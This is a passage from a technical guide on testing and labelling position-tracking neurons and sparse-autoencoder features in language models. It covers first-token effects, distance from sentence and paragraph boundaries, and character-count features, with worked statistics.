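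Position entropy, the entropy of the indices at which the unit is active, is also useful. For the first-ten unit it is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits at any context length, against a maximum of 7 bits in 128-token contexts and 11 bits in 2,048-token ones. Token entropy is the same measure applied to the tokens on which the unit is active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a median token entropy of about 8 bits for features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, that have no close counterpart in ordinary SAEs. This is the entropy of a feature active on roughly 240 equally common tokens. A unit with high token entropy and low position entropy is a good candidate for a positional label.

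### Positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues ran their test on OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and sorted the neurons that passed by the shape of their curves. Oscillatory neurons switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions. A second type is also always active at some positions and never active at others, but it usually switches only once. One-sided neurons reach only one of these extremes. For example, a neuron might never activate in the first 200 tokens and then activate on some later tokens, depending on the text. The remaining neurons depend strongly on position, but no position fully predicts whether they activate, and they tend to have lower mutual information.

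A label for an oscillatory neuron with a clean curve need not mention words. Position explains only part of a one-sided neuron's behaviour, so a label that gave only a position range would predict activations on many tokens where the neuron is inactive.

Ten oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model have active ranges that look alike except for a shift. The shifts are spaced so that the ten together cover all 2,048 positions in the context, and no neuron is redundant. A single neuron leaves the position ambiguous because it is active in several separate ranges, but the combination narrows it down.

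Larger models encode position less exactly. Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and are missing from the larger ones. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and one-sided neurons become more common. Voita and colleagues suspect that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. The cut-off could explain part of the change, because neurons in larger models activate less often and so have less entropy, which limits their mutual information with position. But the cut-off can't easily explain the missing oscillatory neurons. If ten neurons together cover a context, each is active on about a tenth of it or more, which allows up to 0.325 nats of mutual information, far above the cut-off.

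Positional neurons also vary with depth and training. Their number rises and falls twice across the layers, once in roughly the first third and again in the rest, with weaker patterns the second time. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models, strong positional patterns were present after 50,000 batches, but oscillatory neurons appeared only in the version trained for 300,000. The version without positional encoding, also trained for 300,000 batches, relied on simpler positional neurons, such as ones that indicate whether the position is above or below some value.

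Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues repeated the mutual-information test on GPT-2. They compared five copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons that activated on the same inputs in every copy. Between 1% and 5% of neurons did so, and some of these were position neurons with a variety of curves, concentrated in the first three layers. This makes it unlikely that position neurons are accidents of one training run. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find them, since GPT-2 could have learned the same information directly in its position embeddings, with less variation from one text to the next. OPT and GPT-2 both use learned absolute embeddings, so the replication doesn't show that rotary models have such neurons.

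### Trying every token at every position

The residual stream at the input to GPT-2's first layer is just the token's embedding plus the position's embedding, so a labeller can generate every vector that could occur there without using a corpus. Neuronpedia hosts an SAE for this point in GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features and a context size of 128. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6.4 million combinations of token and position within the SAE's range.

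The procedure is to run all of them through the SAE and average each feature's activation over the whole vocabulary, separately at each position. The feature's score is the highest of these averages:

$$s_i = \max_p \; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{x} f_i(x, p)$$

where $f_i(x,p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $x$ at position $p$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A feature for a single word gets a score near zero, because it is inactive on nearly every other token. A positional feature gets a high score because it is active on almost any token at its preferred positions. The scores fall off steeply, and about 50 of the 24,576 features stand out as positional.

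That is 0.2% of the features, about twice EleutherAI's upper limit for the layers of GPT-2. The share may be higher because the SAE takes its input from the residual stream just after the position embedding is added.

This method completely rules out wording as an explanation for a feature's response to position, because every token occurs exactly once at every position. Almost no feature responds to both tokens and positions, and a positional feature's activation hardly varies from token to token. Each of the first few positions has at least one dedicated feature, while later features each cover a range of positions. This is probably because GPT-2's embeddings for neighbouring positions become very similar after the first few, so separate features for them would add little.

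The score measures the height of the peak, not whether the activation varies with position, so a feature that was equally active everywhere would score highly. Subtracting the feature's average over all positions would fix this. More seriously, the method works only at the input. After the first attention layer, a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, and there are far too many possible contexts to try. In later layers, the labeller has to go back to sampling real text.

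The same SAE fails on contexts longer than those it was trained on. GPT-2 accepts contexts of 1,024 tokens, but this SAE was trained on 128-token contexts, so it never received the later position embeddings. Past token 128, its positional features activate in the wrong places, as if the token were much earlier in the text. Its reconstruction of the residual stream becomes worse than a random vector of similar norm. Word features also fail late in the context, where a feature for arrows such as "->" also activates on the word fragment "leep".

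A labeller who ran this SAE on 1,024-token contexts would therefore find that many features unrelated to position seem strongly linked to it. The test contexts should be no longer than the ones the SAE was trained on. SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to break down this way, so the problem may be largely confined to models with learned position embeddings.

### The first token

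The first token needs its own test because in most models it behaves unlike any other. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so the model's vector for it depends only on which token it is. Many attention heads also direct a large share of their weight to it from everywhere else in the context, which researchers call an attention sink. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that heads use the sink to turn off their output. In GPT-2 medium, when the median head attends to the start-of-text marker, it adds a vector to the residual stream that is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

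The vector for the first token also becomes extremely large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary token at the start of a context in seven Llama and Qwen models. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations, meaning that a few entries of the residual vector became far larger than the rest. The same tokens rarely did this later in a context. The exceptions were mostly characters from scripts rare in the training data.

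One or two early feed-forward blocks produce the massive activations. In the affected entries, the block's output is approximately $\lambda(s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the block's input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large constant. The output is ordinary unless $h$ points along $s$. A first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map moves almost any token towards $s$. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the block's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, that entry averages about 8.8 on the affected tokens, while the massive activations reach about 400.

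Each layer rescales the residual vector to a standard length before using it. When a few entries are enormous, this shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so different first tokens end up with nearly the same vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that, after one early layer, the direction of the first token's vector hardly depends on the input. Any neuron or feature whose input weights align with this vector will activate on the first token of nearly every text, whatever else it responds to. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found 105 neurons for the start-of-text marker, which they thought was surprisingly many.

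The first token can distort either score. A unit that is active only there has 0.004 nats of mutual information in 2,048-token contexts, which is below the original cut-off. The variance measure, by contrast, can overstate how positional a unit is. Suppose a unit has an activation of 100 on the first token and varies around zero elsewhere with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of position. In 1,024-token contexts, the first token alone raises its $R^2$ to 0.91.

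The simplest remedy is to compute both scores from the second token onwards and report the first token's activation separately. Voita and colleagues similarly excluded the start-of-text marker when they searched for neurons that detect particular words, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues excluded it from their correlations between models.

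First-token units can also easily get lexical labels. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for features of Llama 3 8B that correspond to parts of speech such as nouns, verbs and pronouns. They checked their candidates on short sentences such as "I see the dog", most of which began with "I". Some features that seemed to belong to a part of speech actually responded to the first token. When they put a different kind of word in front of each sentence, these activations all moved to the new first word. An explainer given only the original sentences could have labelled such a feature "the pronoun I" and found no counterexample.

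It is less clear whether these units respond to the first position or to the marker that usually occupies it. Some models, including Llama, insert a start-of-text marker, so the first word of the text is the second token. Ruscio and colleagues moved this marker to position 8, counting from zero, and measured how much attention the strongest head gave to each position. In Llama 3.2 1B, position 8 attracted 92% of that head's attention on average, and the result was similar in Mistral 7B. When they replaced the marker with an uncommon word, this concentration of attention, called an attention sink, almost vanished in Llama. They conclude that the sink depends on the token rather than the position.

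That seems to conflict with Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who found that almost any token at the start produces massive activations. The two groups used different Llama models, and one measured attention while the other measured the size of the vector, so both results could be correct. Other results suggest that both the marker and the first position matter. With the marker at position 8, the first position in Llama still attracted 59% of the attention of its strongest head. Qwen 2.5 3B, which has no such marker, has a full-strength sink on whatever token comes first. A labeller should therefore run the test with and without the marker, and write "first token" only if the unit stays active in both cases.

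Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, as a first token must. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models that replace some attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the large values concentrate on "Summer" and the first full stop. A unit that reads the shared vector could look like a first-token unit with a few exceptions, or like a sentence-boundary unit that also marks the start of the text. Comparing its activation on the first full stop with its activation on later ones helps to distinguish the two.

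### Later work on rotary models

Ruscio and colleagues found traces of absolute position in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, even though these models use rotary embeddings, which give attention only the distance between two tokens. For each attention head, they predicted the attention scores between tokens from distance alone, allowing a separate value for every distance, and then measured how much more variance the tokens' absolute positions explained. For the most positional head, the gain was 5% in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. The average gain in Llama was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so wording can't be the cause.

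These traces are strongest at positions 0 to 4. They are about four times weaker at positions 5 to 11, then halve by positions 12 to 24, and contribute little after that. The causal mask explains much of this pattern, because one more visible token changes how attention is divided far more near the start than later. The rest comes through the residual stream, which carries information about the first token forward.

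Evidence from encoders, which have no causal mask, fits this account. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes probes trained to recover a token's position from the hidden states of several versions of one encoder. The probes explained 99% of the variance in the early layers of the version with absolute embeddings, but only 6% to 32% in the rotary version, depending on the layer.

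Absolute position also seems to have little influence on what a rotary model predicts. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with next-token frequencies in their training data. The match was almost as good when the text appeared at a different offset than in training. This doesn't rule out positional units, which might affect predictions only slightly or only near the start.

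A labeller should therefore look most closely at the first few dozen tokens of a rotary model. Ruscio and colleagues grouped positions into bins that widen from 5 tokens at the start to 100 further on. The same bins would suit a tuning curve, since they keep detail where the curve is likely to change and average out noise elsewhere. But this advice extends a finding about attention heads to neurons and features, and none of these studies counted the positional neurons in a rotary model. The features that track context position in Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model, are also an exception, since they correlate with position over 1,024 tokens.

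## Testing a unit for distance from sentence, paragraph and text boundaries

A unit that tracks position within the sentence looks almost flat on a tuning curve over absolute position, because the 300th token of a context may open a sentence in one text and close one in another. To find such units, a labeller has to measure distance from the last boundary instead. Sun and colleagues did this for the dense features of Gemma 2 2B. As far as they knew, no earlier work had reported features for sentence or paragraph position.

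### The procedure

One study ran a transformer on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each, about 5.1 million tokens in total. For every token, the study measured the distance back to the last full stop, to the last newline and to the start of the context. It also projected the token's residual-stream vector $x$ onto each dense feature's decoder vector $d$. This projection, $d \cdot x$, is larger the further $x$ extends in the feature's direction. The study computed Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between each feature's projections and each distance, and classified the feature as positional if $|\rho|$ exceeded 0.4 for at least one distance.

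With millions of tokens, a correlation of 0.4 is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the cut-off mainly sets how strong the relationship has to be. Sun and colleagues based it on a plot of all the correlations, in which groups of features were clearly separated from the rest. They describe their cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

Spearman's correlation compares the order of two sets of values and ignores their size. It replaces each value with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. If no values are tied, this simplifies to

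$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$. The result is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. Here is the calculation for an invented feature on "The old bridge closed after heavy rain." The distances run from 1 to 8, so they are also their own ranks.

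| Token | Distance since the last full stop | Projection | Rank of projection | $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 9.1 | 8 | −7 | 49 |
| old | 2 | 7.4 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| bridge | 3 | 8.2 | 7 | −4 | 16 |
| closed | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| after | 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| heavy | 6 | 3.1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| rain | 7 | 3.9 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| . | 8 | 1.2 | 1 | 7 | 49 |

The squared differences add up to 162, so $\rho = 1 - 972/504 \approx -0.93$. The projection falls as the sentence goes on, with small exceptions at "bridge", "after" and "rain". The real test ranks the tokens of all 5,000 contexts together.

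Because the correlation uses ranks, a projection that drops steeply over the first three tokens and then levels off can still score highly, and a few extremely long sentences can't dominate the result. The correlation's sign also gives the direction of the trend, which mutual information does not. However, a unit that is most active at middle distances may score close to zero, because its activation rises and then falls.

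### Why the test uses projections and punctuation

The SAEs in this study use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the Google DeepMind paper on JumpReLU, explains the need for a threshold using the example of a direction that still has low positive values when its feature is inactive. Treating those values as activations would produce false positives.

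For a positional direction, the low values may be informative. If the invented feature had a threshold of 6, only "The", "old" and "bridge" would keep their values, the other five tokens would tie at zero, and the correlation would weaken to −0.85. With a threshold of 9, only "The" would remain active and the correlation would be −0.58, though the model would not have changed. Sun and colleagues used projections because they suspected that the direction itself encodes position, whether or not the value passes the threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes a similar observation about an SAE for GPT-2 small. The SAE's two densest features both follow position in the context and are active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Both would apparently be active on more tokens if the SAE did not keep only the strongest features on each token.

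A label has to describe a feature's activations, which a projection onto the decoder vector does not measure directly. The encoder computes the activations, and its weights need not match the decoder vector. A labeller should therefore repeat the test on the recorded activations. If only the projection passes, a positional label will probably predict the activations badly. The encoder's output before the threshold, $w_{enc} \cdot x + b_{enc}$, is a useful intermediate measure because it uses the feature's own encoder weights and keeps the low values that the threshold removes.

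Full stops and newlines stand in for the starts of sentences and paragraphs, which are harder for a program to find. The count of tokens since the last full stop wrongly restarts after "Dr." and fails to restart after a question mark. Such errors mostly weaken the correlation, so some real sentence trackers may have fallen below 0.4. Tokens at the start of a context also have no earlier full stop to count from, so a labeller has to drop them or count from the first token.

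Text without full stops can cause the opposite error. In tables and some kinds of code, the last full stop may be hundreds of tokens back. Suppose such passages make up 6% of a corpus and contain all of its longest distances. A unit with one value in these passages and a lower value everywhere else would have a correlation of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 0.41$ and would pass, even though it does not count tokens. Restricting the calculation to tokens within about 40 tokens of the last full stop would expose such a unit.

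### Dense features and their opposites

Sun and colleagues tested only features above the 10% density threshold. A feature that tracks distance from a full stop is likely to be dense because every token has such a distance. It is also likely to have an opposite, since many dense SAE features come in pairs whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents a single line in the residual stream.

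To measure this, the researchers gave each feature $i$ a score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e$ and $d$ are the encoder and decoder vectors, and the cosine of two opposite vectors is −1. If both of another feature's vectors point in nearly the opposite direction, the product of the two cosines is nearly 1. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers found no such copies. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same trend appears in GPT-2 small and in SAEs with a different activation function.

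The pairs arise because a feature's activation can't be negative. Suppose the residual stream has a direction whose value is high at the start of a sentence and low at the end. One feature can add that direction to the reconstruction early in the sentence but can't subtract it later, so the SAE needs a second feature, pointing the other way, for the later tokens.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solved the simplest case, in which an SAE represents one varying number. If the number is at its minimum more than half the time, the best solution is a single feature. Otherwise it is exactly two features with opposite decoder vectors, even when the number has an unusual cluster of very high values. When the penalty on activity is small, the switch from one feature to the other comes at the median. This suggests that an on-off unit such as the first-ten unit will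 have no opposite, while a feature that follows a steadily growing distance will usually have one. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so this is only a rough guide.

Dorrell notes that the theory fits the finding that no dense feature is active on more than half of tokens. Feature 697 is an apparent counterexample, with a listed density of 99.1%, but that figure may come from Neuronpedia's 128-token prompts. A feature active over roughly the first half of a 1,024-token context would be active almost everywhere in those prompts, and its opposite would almost never be active.

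SAEs that allow negative activations don't need pairs of opposite features. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both ends of a scale. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how one signed feature replaces each pair in a toy model where paired features are never active together. According to Dorrell, the dense pairs in Gemma 2 also disappear when the SAE can use negative activations. The label for a signed feature has to describe both ends, for example "positive early in a sentence, negative late".

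For an ordinary SAE, a labeller should check whether a dense feature has an opposite before labelling it. The projections onto the two features are nearly negatives of each other, so if one has a correlation of −0.6 with distance, the other will have about 0.6. Both features will pass the distance test, although they track only one quantity. The opposite may also be hard to label alone. In GPT-2 small, the less dense feature in an opposed pair always seemed uninterpretable.

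This advice doesn't apply to every kind of dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what a model's feed-forward blocks compute rather than to reconstruct an activation vector. One feature was active where a sentence was unlikely to end, and another at possible ends of sentences or clauses. The cosine between their decoder vectors was only −0.14, even though the two features sound like opposites. The researchers see no reason to expect opposite pairs in a transcoder, because its features represent operations rather than points along a line.

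### Position features in Gemma 2 2B

Sentence and paragraph trackers mostly appear before layer 10 of the model's 26, while features that track position in the context appear throughout. This fits the wider pattern among dense features, where early ones tend to concern structure and individual tokens, middle ones concern topics, and those in the last layers influence which token comes next.

In layer 5, feature 4341 tracks sentence beginnings, feature 8680 tracks paragraph beginnings, and feature 697 tracks position in the context. The projections of feature 4341 are particularly high in topic sentences.

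Sun and colleagues conclude that feature 8680 tracks real paragraph breaks and that distance from a newline is only a proxy. "Distance since the last newline" would be an obvious label for the feature, because the test measured that quantity. To check this label, they added newlines to a text purely as formatting, without starting new paragraphs. If the label were right, the feature's projection should have jumped back up after each added newline, but it did not.

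A more accurate label would be "the beginning of a paragraph, regardless of line breaks within it". The difference matters most in emails, poems and other text with many short lines, where the newline label would predict high activations at the start of every line and usually be wrong. The check also implies that the correlation test underrates paragraph trackers in such text, because the measured distance restarts at line breaks within a paragraph and the feature does not.

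The check is persuasive evidence against some descriptions of feature 8680, but several others are still possible. If the real paragraph breaks were blank lines and the added ones were single line breaks, a feature that counted from the last blank line would give the same result. A feature that responds to a change of topic would also give that result. A labeller could test these possibilities by removing the break between two paragraphs and by adding a blank line in the middle of one. The published example covers only one feature, so each other paragraph tracker needs its own check before it gets the same label.

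### When two distances overlap

Most paragraphs end with a full stop followed by a newline, so the distances from the last full stop and the last newline tend to rise and reset together. Features that correlate strongly with one distance also correlate strongly with the other, and some pass both the sentence and paragraph tests. Sun and colleagues had to put each feature in a single category for their overview of the layers, so they counted features that passed both tests as sentence trackers because they trusted the sentence test more. The overview therefore undercounts the features that passed the paragraph test.

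Partial correlation helps to separate the two distances. It estimates how strongly the projection $a$ is related to the distance from the full stop, $s$, once the distance from the newline, $q$, has been taken into account:

$$\rho_{as \cdot q} = \frac{\rho_{as} - \rho_{aq}\,\rho_{sq}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{aq}^2)(1-\rho_{sq}^2)}}$$

Suppose a feature correlates at 0.55 with $s$ and 0.45 with $q$, and the two distances correlate at 0.6 with each other. The feature passes both tests. Its partial correlation is about 0.39 with $s$ but only about 0.18 with $q$, which suggests that most of its correlation with distance from a newline comes from its correlation with distance from a full stop.

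Another useful test compares a unit's values on the first words of paragraphs with its values on the first words of later sentences. A pure sentence tracker should have similar values on both, while a paragraph tracker should be high only on the first words of paragraphs.

Some features may fall in between because they mix sentence and paragraph position. Sun and colleagues point out that the training objective does little to keep an SAE's dense features separate. Two features that are active on most tokens can reconstruct the same plane in the residual stream from many different pairs of directions, and the SAE may learn a pair that combines the two positions. Feature 4341 could be an example. Topic sentences often open paragraphs, so a mixture would produce the extra strength that the researchers observed in topic sentences. The label "start of a sentence, more strongly at the start of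 a paragraph" would describe such a feature better than either half alone.

### Are dense features artefacts?

These tests are worth running only if dense features reflect something in the model. Anthropic's researchers write that they had often assumed dense features were uninterpretable noise, until they found plausible interpretations for six of the ten in their transcoder. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind modified SAE training to remove dense features.

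The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of features active per token. One feature active on 50% of tokens gets the same penalty as ten features active on 5% each, so nothing discourages a dense feature that helps the reconstruction. The researchers therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so the penalty for a feature with frequency $f$ is proportional to $f + f^2/f_0$. With $f_0 = 0.1$, this expression is 3.0 for the single dense feature and totals 0.75 for the ten sparser ones.

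On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the modified SAEs largely eliminated the dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Automated interpretability scores, with each feature weighted by how often it was active, stayed about the same or improved. In both the standard and modified SAEs, features that were active more often tended to score lower.

Those scores are weaker evidence against positional features than they seem, because they depend on automatically written labels, and a low score could reflect a bad label on a meaningful feature. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post about this penalty, raised a related objection. If dense features are directions within a part of the residual stream that is always in use, splitting them could raise the scores while moving the SAE further from what the model represents.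 The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible. They had already warned that the penalty might just split each dense feature into several sparser ones that are equally hard to interpret.

A sentence tracker could be split across ten features that each cover a few distances from the full stop. All ten might fall below the 10% density limit, and rank correlation would miss most of the features that cover the middle of the range.

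Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an artefact of SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense features and set that part of the model's activations to zero. A new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense features. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equally large set of features that were not dense, and dense features came back. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have appeared in every run. Dense features also persisted with more training, and their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

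This experiment is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense features, but it is less direct evidence about sentence and paragraph trackers, which are mostly in layers before the tenth. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense features are linked to regulating the model's uncertainty and 20% to the first letter of the next token. The early layers probably behave the same way, but repeating the experiment at layer 5 and then running the correlation test would show whether this holds for positional features.

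The experiment also doesn't show that every dense feature has its own meaning. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different individual features within it. Feature 4341 may therefore have no exact counterpart in another SAE for the same layer, even if that SAE represents sentence position equally well. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones, and all their categories together cover less than half of the dense features they found. A dense feature that fails all three distance tests may have a role that nobody has identified yet, so "no positional role found" is a safer label than "noise".

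In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues argue that sparse features are the wrong way to represent the dense part of the activations, though they accept that this part matters to the model. They add a small linear component alongside the SAE to absorb it. If that component also absorbs the information about sentence and paragraph position, the SAE may have no positional features left to label. A labeller could still run the same correlation test on the component's directions, since the test needs only a direction and a set of distances.

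## Testing a unit for character counts and text length

A unit that is most active in the middle of a line can fail the rank correlation test even if it tracks position closely. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by plotting tuning curves of activation against the number of characters since the last newline. In their line-breaking study, first published in October 2025, they traced the count from the model's first layers to its prediction of a newline. Later work on open models uses the same method.

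### Tuning curves from rewrapped text

The method needs prose in which the line breaks carry no meaning. Gurnee and colleagues removed every newline from a varied corpus and rewrapped the text at a fixed width, breaking each line after the last word that fit. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5.

Rewrapping weakens the link between position and wording. In ordinary text, newlines tend to follow headings, list items and the ends of paragraphs, so certain words cluster at the start of a line. In rewrapped prose, lines break wherever space runs out, so over enough text a common word appears at nearly every position in the line. Counting still helps the model predict the new breaks. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicts them in the right places with high probability at every width.

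Each token then gets a character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline, including its own. In a line that opens "The ferry was late", the four words have counts of 3, 9, 13 and 18. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over tokens with similar counts, and kept the features whose curves were smooth and varied a lot between counts. Smoothness matters because a rare feature that happens to activate strongly on a few tokens can produce a jagged curve with high variance.

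Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used explicit thresholds for this step. They wrapped *Pride and Prejudice* at line widths of 30 to 80 characters and ran it through Google's Gemma 3 4B. A curve passed if it peaked between 10 and 70 characters, had a peak prominence (height above the surrounding curve) of at least 0.4, and was 8 to 35 characters wide at half its height. Across the model's 34 layers, 142 transcoder features passed. They consider this filter too loose because it accepts any single bump, even a blunt one. A labeller who uses it should still look at every curve.

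### The features that count characters

In Haiku, ten features from a dictionary of 10 million had curves of this kind. Each is active over one stretch of the line, and the stretches overlap, so for most character counts two features are active. On the word "called" in the prompt about aluminium and tin, for example, the two active features cover roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The stretches widen as the count rises.

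The ten features alone closely approximate a single curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors at each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Within those six dimensions, the 150 points form the curve, which twists somewhat like a helix.

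This geometry explains why the features have peaks. If the model stored the count along a straight line, it would need 150 steps in one direction, each large enough to stand out from the noise, and the vectors for high counts would be very long. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. A feature that points towards one part of the curve is most active there and less active on either side.

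An accurate linear probe is weak evidence of how any single unit behaves. After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but it can reach that accuracy by combining many features that each rise and then fall along the line, without any feature that climbs steadily. Despite the high $R^2$, probes trained to pick out the exact count had a typical error of about 5 characters, so a label such as "the 43rd character of the line" would be more precise than the model's count.

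Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges, which makes it less likely that the ten features are an accident of one training run. Some features did split, however. Three are active at about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to tokens near the end of the line. A labeller that pooled all the widths could get similar curves for all three, so plotting each width separately is worthwhile.

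A labeller also has to check that the unit counts characters rather than tokens, since the two counts rise together. Haiku's first-layer attention heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the newline by about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. A simple check is to compare the unit's activations on tokens at the same index in lines of short and long words. The tenth token, for example, might be 30 characters into one line and 60 into another. The activations will be similar if the unit counts tokens and different if it counts characters.

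### Why a rank correlation misses a hill

Suppose a feature's activation rises linearly from 0 at 32 characters to 10 at 62 characters, then falls back to 0 at 92. In lines of 150 characters, with every count equally common, its rank correlation with the count is only −0.24, well short of the 0.4 cut-off that Sun and colleagues used for sentence and paragraph position. If the peak were exactly in the middle of the line, the correlation would be zero because the rise and fall would cancel out.

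The correlation also depends on line width. In 80-character lines, the same feature has a correlation of 0.87 because each line ends before the activation falls back to zero. A labeller who tested the feature only on lines of this width, as in old emails, would conclude that its activation rises along the line, while one who tested it on wider text would probably discard it. The tuning curve is the same in both cases, except that the shorter lines cut it off earlier.

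Variance and mutual information detect the feature because they do not depend on the order of the counts. The variance of this tuning curve is about 9.3. If the words add noise with a variance of 1, the count explains about 90% of the total variance. The feature is active at 59 of the 150 counts, and without noise its mutual information with the count is 0.67 nats, the highest possible value for a unit active that often. These measures can show that a unit depends on the count, but only the plot shows whether the curve is a hill, a slope or something else.

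A tuning curve predicts the activation from the count. Some studies instead predict the count from a single unit's activation, which works badly for a hill-shaped curve because each activation level occurs on both sides of the peak. For the feature that peaks at 62 characters in 150-character lines, the best possible prediction of the count from the activation has an $R^2$ of about 0.06.

### Line width and characters remaining

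Haiku's line-width features activate on newline tokens, and their activation depends on the length of the line that just ended. A tuning curve over the tokens inside a line would not show them, so the labeller has to restrict the data to newlines and plot activation against the length of the preceding line.

The model then compares the width with the character count. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads attend from the current token back to the previous newline when the count is slightly less than the line width. Their output activates features for the number of characters remaining. One head isn't enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku therefore uses several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

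Testing a unit on text wrapped at many widths can show whether it tracks the character count or the characters remaining, which is unclear at a single width because each determines the other. Suppose a unit peaks 62 characters into a line in text wrapped at 150. Rewrapping the text at 100 characters gives a different result for each possible role.

| What the unit tracks | Peak at width 150 | Expected peak at width 100 |
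|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last newline | 62 | 62 |
| Characters remaining in the line | 62 (88 remaining) | 12 (88 remaining) |
| Share of the line already filled | 62 (41%) | 41 (41%) |

A few of Haiku's later features depend on two quantities. One, which the researchers call a break predictor, is active only if the next word is too long for the remaining space. If its activation were averaged over all next words, it would seem to rise towards the end of the line, and a labeller might write "near the end of a line". Plotting activation on a grid of characters remaining against next-word length reveals the condition. Other features are active after a line that ended early and track how much space was left. This helps the model because the next word was presumably too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues warn that someone reading excerpts might dismiss these as "newline" features.

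Similarly, dozens of the main features seemed to be vaguely about newlines and wrapped text, and the researchers understood their roles only after testing them on synthetic text. The same approach works for other layouts. In 20 Markdown tables, which use vertical bars to separate columns in plain text, the researchers found features that are active on the bars of a particular row or column. An explainer given only the excerpts could reasonably label such a feature "vertical bar".

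Marks other than the newline may also affect the count. In listings of code changes, the text to be counted starts after the string "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt, attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to it, and the model's newline prediction broke down. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

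### Whether the model uses the count

A smooth tuning curve shows that a feature follows the count, but the model might not use that feature. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the ablation test, they zeroed the part of the residual stream in the character-count subspace at one early layer, and compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise.

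In the patching test, they changed the count without changing the text. The aluminium prompt ends 42 characters into a line. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count from the model's activations and added the average vector for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this on the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, keeping the two counts six characters apart so that they stayed consistent. Altering only the six dimensions of the count curve changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of test worked for the number of characters remaining, whose curve lies mostly in two dimensions.

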